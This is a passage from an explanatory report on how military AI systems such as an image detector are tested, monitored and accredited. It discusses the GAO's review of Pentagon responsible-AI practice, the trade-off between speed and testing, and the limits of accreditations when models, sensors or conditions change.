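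The British rules put more weight on named people. The main one is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Under it, defence organisations appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how their organisations apply the policy. These officers also report publicly on how the policy works in practice, as in the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). Naming an officer makes it clearer who must answer for a failure, but finding the failure still takes suitable test data. The American manual is unusually specific about test data.

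### Ten AI projects under review

There is little public evidence on whether programmes follow the rules. The best is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review of "Responsible AI", the Department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. This approach is based on a 2021 memorandum with six general tenets and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of effort. The review is therefore better evidence of how the Department oversees AI than of whether programmes comply with the test manual.

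GAO surveyed ten parts of the Department in summer 2025, asking each about one AI project. The projects included tools that identify targets and process surveillance, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ. The table combines figures from that story and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

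| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Project requirements | 4 had none that matched the tenets |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up or begun to |

Every AI tool has some risk in operational use, so the six teams in the first row that had identified one may simply have looked harder than the other four. The four that had found none are arguably more worrying, although a project in its early stages may not have reached the point of identifying risks.

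The second row matters more for brittleness. If nobody watches a detector's outputs, a fall in accuracy after a move can go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong. The three officials didn't rule out monitoring, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But monitoring is easier to build in at the start than to add later, because the system has to store its inputs and outputs and someone has to pay for analysts to check them. Not knowing whether a system will be monitored is therefore a problem even early in a project.

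Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memorandum rather than a Department instruction, though the people who build these tools understood them to be important. A project that lacks requirements matching the tenets may therefore not have broken a binding rule.

The sample is also very small. According to GAO, the Department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. GAO did not pick its ten projects at random, and it cautioned that the results do not show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects.

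By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division of the office coordinating this work had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials thought it was unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort were incomplete in April. A working council meant to help different parts of the Department share information did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials from four parts of the Department told GAO that they had run into problems during that gap that more collaboration could have eased.

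The armed services have their own test agencies, and the division mainly provides tools, guidance and coordination, so these vacancies do not leave three people to test all of the Pentagon's AI. The staff shortage probably harms small projects more than large ones, because their teams may never have tested a learned model and may have nobody obvious to ask.

The Department agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staffing problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The Department had done neither by 22 October, but the review had come out only eight days earlier.

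### Less oversight and shorter deadlines

In a May 2025 memorandum, shortly before GAO's survey, the Secretary of Defense ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. A second memorandum, issued in November after the survey, called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements across the Department, but also for better test infrastructure. GAO had finished drafting its report on weapons testing by then and did not assess the effects of the November changes.

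The law still requires the office to approve operational test plans for major defence programmes, but AI tools are often much smaller. A detector that a unit adds to its existing drones may cost a tiny fraction of the price of a new aircraft. The cuts are therefore more likely to affect scrutiny of such software than of major programmes like a new bomber.

In January 2026 the Department issued a new AI strategy that put speed first. It sets a target of fielding leading models within 30 days of release and creates a board that can waive non-statutory requirements, including those on testing. According to GAO, the strategy also directs officials to measure how new tools affect the mission. This could be a useful check if they measure failures as well as successes. The strategy redefines Responsible AI partly by reference to models whose terms of use do not restrict lawful military applications.

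The four datasets are required by a Department manual rather than an act of Congress, so the board could presumably waive the independent test set for a programme, but not the legal requirement for an approved operational test plan on a major programme. The strategy also requires the Department's AI office to bring existing policy into line with it, according to EconoTimes, so the test rules of December 2024 may change.

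Congress, by contrast, has added some requirements. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Department to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. It also requires the Department to notify Congress of waivers under Directive 3000.09. The new board cannot waive these duties because they are statutory. A common framework would help most with generative AI, for which the test manual contains no guidance.

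Some kinds of test can cover a lot in thirty days. An analyst who checks one long answer from a language model every five minutes can check 96 in an eight-hour day, or 1,920 in the roughly 20 working days of a month. If the analyst found no serious errors, that would rule out a rate of serious errors above about 1 in 640 on similar questions. Ten analysts could check ten times as many answers.

The questions, the correct answers and the software for running the tests all have to exist beforehand. The Department sought such software, called an evaluation harness, in March 2026. A good harness would let testers give each new model the same secret questions on the day it came out. The scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that results can depend heavily on the harness, so testers would have to run the model with the same memory and tools that soldiers will use. Thirty days is too short to collect new photographs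 through a northern winter, or to find out how a tired staff officer behaves after weeks of relying on the model.

### The argument over speed

One argument for moving fast is that the ordinary process is slow. GAO found in 2025 that the Department expected 79 major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Six years earlier, before a reform meant to speed things up, the average for a similar group was 10 years. A model trained at the start of such a programme would be out of date by the end. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is a greater danger to national security than "imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports.

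Delaying deployment for testing can also lead to deaths. If a rocket launcher kills soldiers while a detector that would have found it is still being tested, the delay contributed to their deaths, although no investigation will record this. Even long test programmes miss problems. One run in the desert would not have found Maven's trouble with snow, which the war in Ukraine exposed.

However, faults that users discover in combat do much more harm than those found on a test range. Soldiers who switch off one bad tool, as special operators in Somalia did with early Maven software, may also be slow to try a better one. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", because good testing shows operators what a system can and cannot do.

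How much testing to do depends on a few quantities that both sides tend to leave unstated. Let q be the chance that a tool has a serious fault and d the chance that a test would find it. Let H be the number of lives the fault would cost before users noticed it. The test takes m months, and a tool without the fault saves B lives a month. Counting only lives, the test is worth the delay if

q d H > (1 − q) m B

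Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tool has a serious fault, the test has a 50% chance of finding it, the fault would kill 50 people, and a sound tool saves two lives a month. The test then saves 5 lives on average. Each month of testing loses 1.6 lives on average, because there is an 80% chance that the tool is sound. A one-month test is therefore well worth doing, but a six-month test would lose 9.6 lives, so the army should field the tool at once. If the fault would kill 150 people, even the six-month test is justified, because it saves 15 lives on average.

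These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get, but the calculation shows where the two sides disagree. People who favour speed tend to assume that users will spot faults early, so that H is small. This is plausible for a tool that suggests photographs for an analyst to look at, since she sees its mistakes all day. It is much less plausible for a weapon that attacks without waiting for a person, or for a list of a thousand targets that officers must approve in a day. People who favour caution tend to assume that tests find the important faults, so that d is large, but for a brittle model this is true only if the tests include the conditions in which it fails.

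It also suggests that speed and testing are only partly in conflict, because a shorter test that finds the same faults saves time without weakening the testing. GAO reaches a similar view from its work on ordinary weapons. It says tests tend to reveal problems that began with unrealistic plans, though programmes often blame the testing for delays. GAO recommends earlier and more frequent tests with regular feedback from users. The Department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly agreed with five.

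The argument that field use finds faults also depends on somebody recording what the model did and comparing it with what was really there. The Maven team could repair its models in 2022 because people noticed that the scores had collapsed and had new satellite images to train on. A programme that fields a model in 30 days and does not monitor it takes on the risks of early use but misses most of what it could learn. An official who wants to cut the tests before fielding should therefore be stricter about monitoring afterwards. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey could not vouch for monitoring.

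## What can an accreditation cover, and when does it lapse?

After testing, someone must decide whether the army may use its detector, and for what. The Department has detailed rules for such decisions about simulations, and much of their logic also applies to learned models.

### What the record contains

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 lists the minimum contents of an accreditation record. The record must identify the version of the simulation, any associated data and the specific intended use. It must also contain the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, and the results of the checks, including limitations, risks and assumptions. It must name the authority and record the decision.

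Most of these entries limit what the accreditation covers. If a test agency accredits version 3.2 of a snow simulation for testing cameras, it has not accredited version 3.3, or the use of version 3.2 for testing radar. Neither the instruction nor its companion for operational testing, Manual 5000.102, sets an expiry date for accreditations. The Department expects verification and validation to continue throughout a simulation's life, but there is no deadline for reviewing an old accreditation.

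The Department of Defense manual requires the operational test agency to plan its acceptance criteria at the start of the process, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. Otherwise, an agency that has already seen an 8% error rate may be tempted to decide that 8% is acceptable.

Evaluators also must not validate a simulation with data that developers used to create, fit or train it. For a learned model, this rule would forbid testing on the training pictures but allow testing on the 2,000 held-out desert pictures.

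### The rule on extrapolation

Another provision of the manual, more relevant to brittleness, bars the agency from accrediting a simulation until evaluators have verified and validated it for the intended region of the operating envelope. The validation plan must list the conditions that the evaluators will vary. It must also list any other conditions that could affect the results, because a simulation may be valid in some conditions and not in others.

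Under the manual's paragraph on extrapolation, evaluators should collect live data, meaning measurements from real tests or operations, so that they extrapolate as little as possible. Where they have none, they can look for evidence in expert review, a more detailed simulation, or how strongly the results respond to changes in the inputs. They can also validate a simulation part by part. In some cases they can use physical laws or other well-established knowledge to extend a result from one part of the envelope to another, provided they understand the limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

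The Department allows extrapolation if there is a good reason for it, but does not define how good the reason must be. The only warning in the paragraph is that missing live data "may prevent" accreditation in some instances, so a strict agency and a lenient one could decide the same case differently.

Reasons to trust results outside the tested conditions are easier to find for a simulation than for a learned model. In one example, evaluators have checked a simulated camera against real pictures from 1,000 and 2,000 metres, where a tank is 70 and 35 pixels long. The simulation makes the tank 23 pixels long from 3,000 metres. This matches the length calculated from geometry, so the evaluators have a sound reason to trust the result without flying higher.

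Suppose the detector finds 97% of tanks from 1,000 metres and 95% from 2,000. A straight line through those figures gives 93% from 3,000 metres, but no law justifies that extrapolation. Physics can predict how the picture will change, but not how the detector will respond. The detector might find only 60% if it relies on wheels or gun barrels that disappear as the tank shrinks from 35 pixels to 23.

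Validating the system part by part does not help much either. Engineers can test the camera, the detector and the analyst's display separately, but the layers inside the network have no specified functions to test them against.

The manual's requirement to quantify uncertainty is more useful. Evaluators must estimate, even roughly, both the uncertainty that shrinks with more samples and the uncertainty that does not. For a detector that nobody has tested over snow, an expert might put the error rate anywhere between 5% and 50%. If the maximum acceptable error rate is 7%, that range gives the authority no basis for approval.

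### An accreditation for the detector

Applying these rules to the detector extends them beyond their purpose, because the Department wrote the manual for simulations whose results replace live data in a test. One example is the F-35 fighter's Joint Simulation Environment, which DOT&E says made adequate testing of the aircraft possible. The central question for both the detector and such simulations is still whether anyone has evidence from the conditions of use.

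Officials have begun to accredit learned models. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery and manages the development of Maven's models, announced a pilot accreditation programme in 2024. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024), the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, promised a standardised evaluation framework and hoped that the rest of the Department would eventually adopt the same standards. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports that the agency ran an accreditation campaign for industry's computer vision models in 2026, scheduled to last until 21 July.

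An accreditation for the army's detector might look like this. All of the entries are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Version | Detector 3.2, as compressed for the drone's computer |
| Intended use | Choosing which drone pictures an analyst looks at first |
| Sensor | One named model of daylight colour camera |
| Altitude | 1,000 to 2,000 metres |
| Terrain | Sand and dry scrub in one named region |
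| Season and light | April to September, full daylight |
| Limits over sand | Misses at most 5% of uncovered vehicles; flags at most 7% of other pictures |
| Limits over scrub | At most 12% for each |
| Evidence | 2,000 independent pictures per terrain, half with uncovered vehicles; a smaller set with netted vehicles |
| Known weakness | Finds only 40% of vehicles under camouflage nets |
| Excluded uses | Attacking without an analyst's decision; declaring an area free of vehicles |
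| Monitoring over sand | Each week an analyst labels 100 random pictures, and 12 errors suspend use; each month the drone photographs 20 of the army's own vehicles, and 4 misses suspend use |
| Expiry | After six months, or on any change to the version, sensor, region or use |
| Authority | A named officer, with the date |

The version entry names the drone's computer because compressing or converting a model can change its behaviour. This can matter in practice, since NGA has made sure its models can run on other machine learning platforms.

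The limits apply to the true error rates, so the measured rates have to be lower. Over sand, the detector missed 30 of the 1,000 test vehicles, so the testers can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below about 4%, which is within the limit. Over scrub, it missed 100 of 1,000, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of 11.7%, which is only just within the limit.

The weekly check works well for false alarms. In a quiet area, where one picture in 100 shows a vehicle, the detector makes about five errors in 100 pictures. It would reach 12 by chance about once in four and a half years. If the false alarm rate rose to 20%, there would be a 99% chance that the detector would be suspended after the first weekly sample.

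But those 100 pictures contain only about one vehicle, so they show almost nothing about how often the detector misses vehicles, which is why there is a monthly check with the army's own vehicles. A detector that still misses 3% of vehicles has about a 0.3% chance of missing four or more out of 20. If its miss rate had risen to 39%, the chance would be 98%.

### Four changes

Contractors add new desert pictures to the training data, retrain the detector and produce version 3.3. The old results describe a different function, so they are no longer direct evidence about the detector in use. The test pictures and the criteria remain useful, and the testers can run version 3.3 on the same 2,000 pictures of sand as a regression test.

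| | 3.3 right | 3.3 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 right | 1,870 | 50 |
| 3.2 wrong | 60 | 20 |

The new version's accuracy is 96.5%, up from 96%, a difference small enough to be luck. It also gets 50 pictures wrong that the old version got right. If 40 of those show the same type of fuel truck, the army has lost the ability to find that truck, even though the overall score went up. Testers therefore need to look at which pictures had different results, as well as how many.

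A regression test can show that the new version still does what the old one did on the stored pictures, but not whether it has a new weakness in conditions those pictures leave out. Underspecification makes such a weakness a real possibility. The stored pictures also become less useful as a test each time the contractor tunes the model using its results on them. Rerunning them takes minutes because they are already labelled, so most of the work of reapproval is collecting and labelling new pictures. The unit can keep using version 3.2 in the meantime, because its accreditation is still valid.

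**A new sensor.** Here the model is the same but its inputs change. The Air Force's missile program is a warning against assuming that the old results carry over. Testers can check cheaply whether they do by mounting both cameras on one drone and photographing the same scenes. The correct label is the same for both pictures, so the detector can be wrong with the new camera and right with the old one only if its two answers differ. Hence

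error with new camera ≤ error with old camera + share of pairs with different answers

These pairs don't need labels. If the answers differ in 20 of 1,000 pairs, the new camera adds at most about three percentage points of error, with 95% confidence. The limits over sand allow a smaller increase than that, so the army would still have to label some pictures, but it would know that accuracy had not collapsed. The result holds only for conditions like those in the pairs. A change from colour to infrared would probably produce so many different answers that the testers would have to start again.

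**A new theatre.** If part of the army moves north, the accreditation remains valid for the units still in the desert, but it never covered use in snow. Under the logic of Manual 5000.102, the authority would review the earlier work for its relevance to the new use and wait for validation in the new region before approving that use. For a move to another desert, expert review and a few hundred local pictures might be enough. The authority would need the pictures as well as the review because local vehicles may differ even if the sand does not.

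When an enemy changes camouflage, the model version, camera, region and season all stay the same, so the army's own records don't show the change. How much of the accreditation remains valid depends on how the testers reported their results. If the enemy starts covering every vehicle with the kind of net used in the test, a separate detection rate for netted vehicles still holds, but an overall rate does not. If the enemy uses a new kind of net, the army has no evidence of how well the model detects vehicles under it.

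Monitoring could easily miss this change. Over the quiet stretch of desert, alarms fall only from 592 to 535 per 10,000 pictures when every vehicle is under a net, which looks like a slightly quieter week. The monthly check would also miss it, because it uses the army's own vehicles, which are uncovered. The best evidence would come from vehicles that the detector missed but patrols or radar found, so the accreditation should require units to report those.

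The risk of such unnoticed changes is a good reason to add the expiry date that the Department's rules lack. If there is a 3% chance each month that the enemy changes something without the army noticing, the evidence has a 17% chance of being out of date after six months and a 31% chance after a year. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, but it is surely higher in a war than on a training range.

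### Four ways to approve a model

People who want the army to approve learned models in a responsible way disagree about what it should approve, and their proposals deal differently with unforeseen conditions.

A former chief AI officer of NGA argues for narrow approvals in *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Evaluators would score a model statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and accredit it for that use, instead of giving it blanket government approval. NGA's pilot may develop in this direction, because NGA made it part of the chief AI officer's responsibilities.

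A narrow approval does not permit use in unforeseen conditions, but the detector still produces answers in them. The approval protects a unit only if someone notices that the conditions no longer match the document. Snow is easy to notice, but a road-repair firm buying surplus army trucks is much harder. The former officer also argues that high-quality AI is the safest AI. That is true within the tested conditions, but the detector's 96% over sand did not protect a unit in the north.

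A second proposal is to approve a model provisionally and maintain the approval with evidence from use. This can catch a problem that nobody predicted, provided that somebody learns the right answers and the unit can tolerate the failures that come first. If the detector processes 100 pictures of vehicles a day and its miss rate rises to 39% just after a monthly check, it will miss about 1,170 of them before the next check, instead of the usual 90. An army might accept that for a tool that only sorts pictures for analysts, but it could hardly accept the equivalent for a weapon that attacks on its own.

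Continuous approval also depends on choosing the right measures. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that a system's technical measures may not correlate directly with its operational performance. The detector's error rate could stay the same even if tired analysts stopped reading its alarms.

European aviation guidance focuses more on how developers build a model, an approach the European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls learning assurance. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and keep training and test data separate. They then check how well the trained model generalises and whether it behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer. The guidance applies to models that stop learning before approval.

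A disciplined process should leave fewer conditions unforeseen, because it makes developers search for gaps in their data. But if they never think of snow, it will be missing from the definition, the training data and the tests, and every step will appear complete. Because of underspecification, the same process can also produce models with different weaknesses, so certifying the process cannot replace testing each model it produces.

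The remaining proposal is the assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through such an argument, from the safety requirements for the whole system to the data, the trained model and its deployment. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version for the Department, written by staff of its AI office and two research organisations. Under this framework, developers defend one main claim, that the system will do its job at acceptable risk throughout its life, as long as it stays within its "defined scope".

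For the detector, the main claim might rest on three smaller ones. The first is that it meets its error limits over sand and scrub, and the evidence for this is the 4,000 test pictures. The second is that units will not use it anywhere else, which the army could support by having the software switch off outside the region. The third is that a unit will notice if performance falls, which the monitoring calculations above support only in part. Writing the argument out makes this weak point easy to find and shows how doubts add up. If each smaller claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 86%.

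The main claim remains true even if the detector fails in snow, as long as snow is outside its defined scope. Kapusta and colleagues address this gap partly by requiring developers to document foreseeable misuse. They also want reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies a risk the original case may have missed. Theirs is the most explicit of the four proposals about how to handle surprises, but the procedure starts only after someone has noticed one.

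The framework leaves others to set the acceptable levels of performance and risk, which are the hardest numbers to set. Kapusta and colleagues report no trial on a real system, and they acknowledge that practical use will require more detail. Developers who write their own case have an interest in its conclusion, so an independent reviewer should look for conditions they left out.

These proposals are compatible, and the invented accreditation above already combines narrow permission with monitoring. The choice between them matters most when money or time is short. If a contractor retrains a model every week, an army would get more from monitoring and automatic regression tests than from a long written argument that is out of date within a week.

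### Models without a fixed use

A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, is harder to accredit because its users decide what to use it for after delivery. In a single day, an officer may ask it to summarise a report, translate an intercepted message and identify which of three vehicles is a missile launcher. The instruction's definition of a specific intended use begins with the class of problem, which nobody has fixed for such a model.

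The former NGA officer proposes letting general models organise the work and leave each task to a specialised tool that evaluators have accredited for it. This would improve the tasks the tools do, but organising is also a task that can go wrong. If the general model chooses the right tool and sends it the right picture 95% of the time, and the tool then finds 97% of vehicles, the combination finds about 92%. The model might also pass on a false premise, such as an analyst's mistaken belief that one of the three vehicles must be a launcher. The tool's accreditation would not cover either error.

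The version entry is also a problem, because a supplier that runs the model on its own computers can change it without changing its name. The harness matters too. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same puzzle games differed greatly between two harnesses. An accreditation would therefore have to specify the standing instructions, memory, tools and settings along with the model, and the supplier would have to agree not to change any of them without notice. Such an agreement would be hard to reconcile with a policy of fielding each new model within 30 days.

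Excluded uses are also harder to prevent when officers reach the model through a chat window, which accepts any request, than with the desert detector, which can only flag a picture or not. Engineers could instead give officers a form for each approved task, such as one that accepts a report and returns a summary. The model would then be much easier to accredit, but it would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

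If an army wants to keep the open chat window, it can accredit the model for a list of tasks and measure how often users ask for something else. Each month, an analyst could check a random sample of 300 requests against the list. If 60 of them fall outside it, about a fifth of the model's use is unaccredited. The authority can then have evaluators test the model on the most common of those requests, or have engineers block them.
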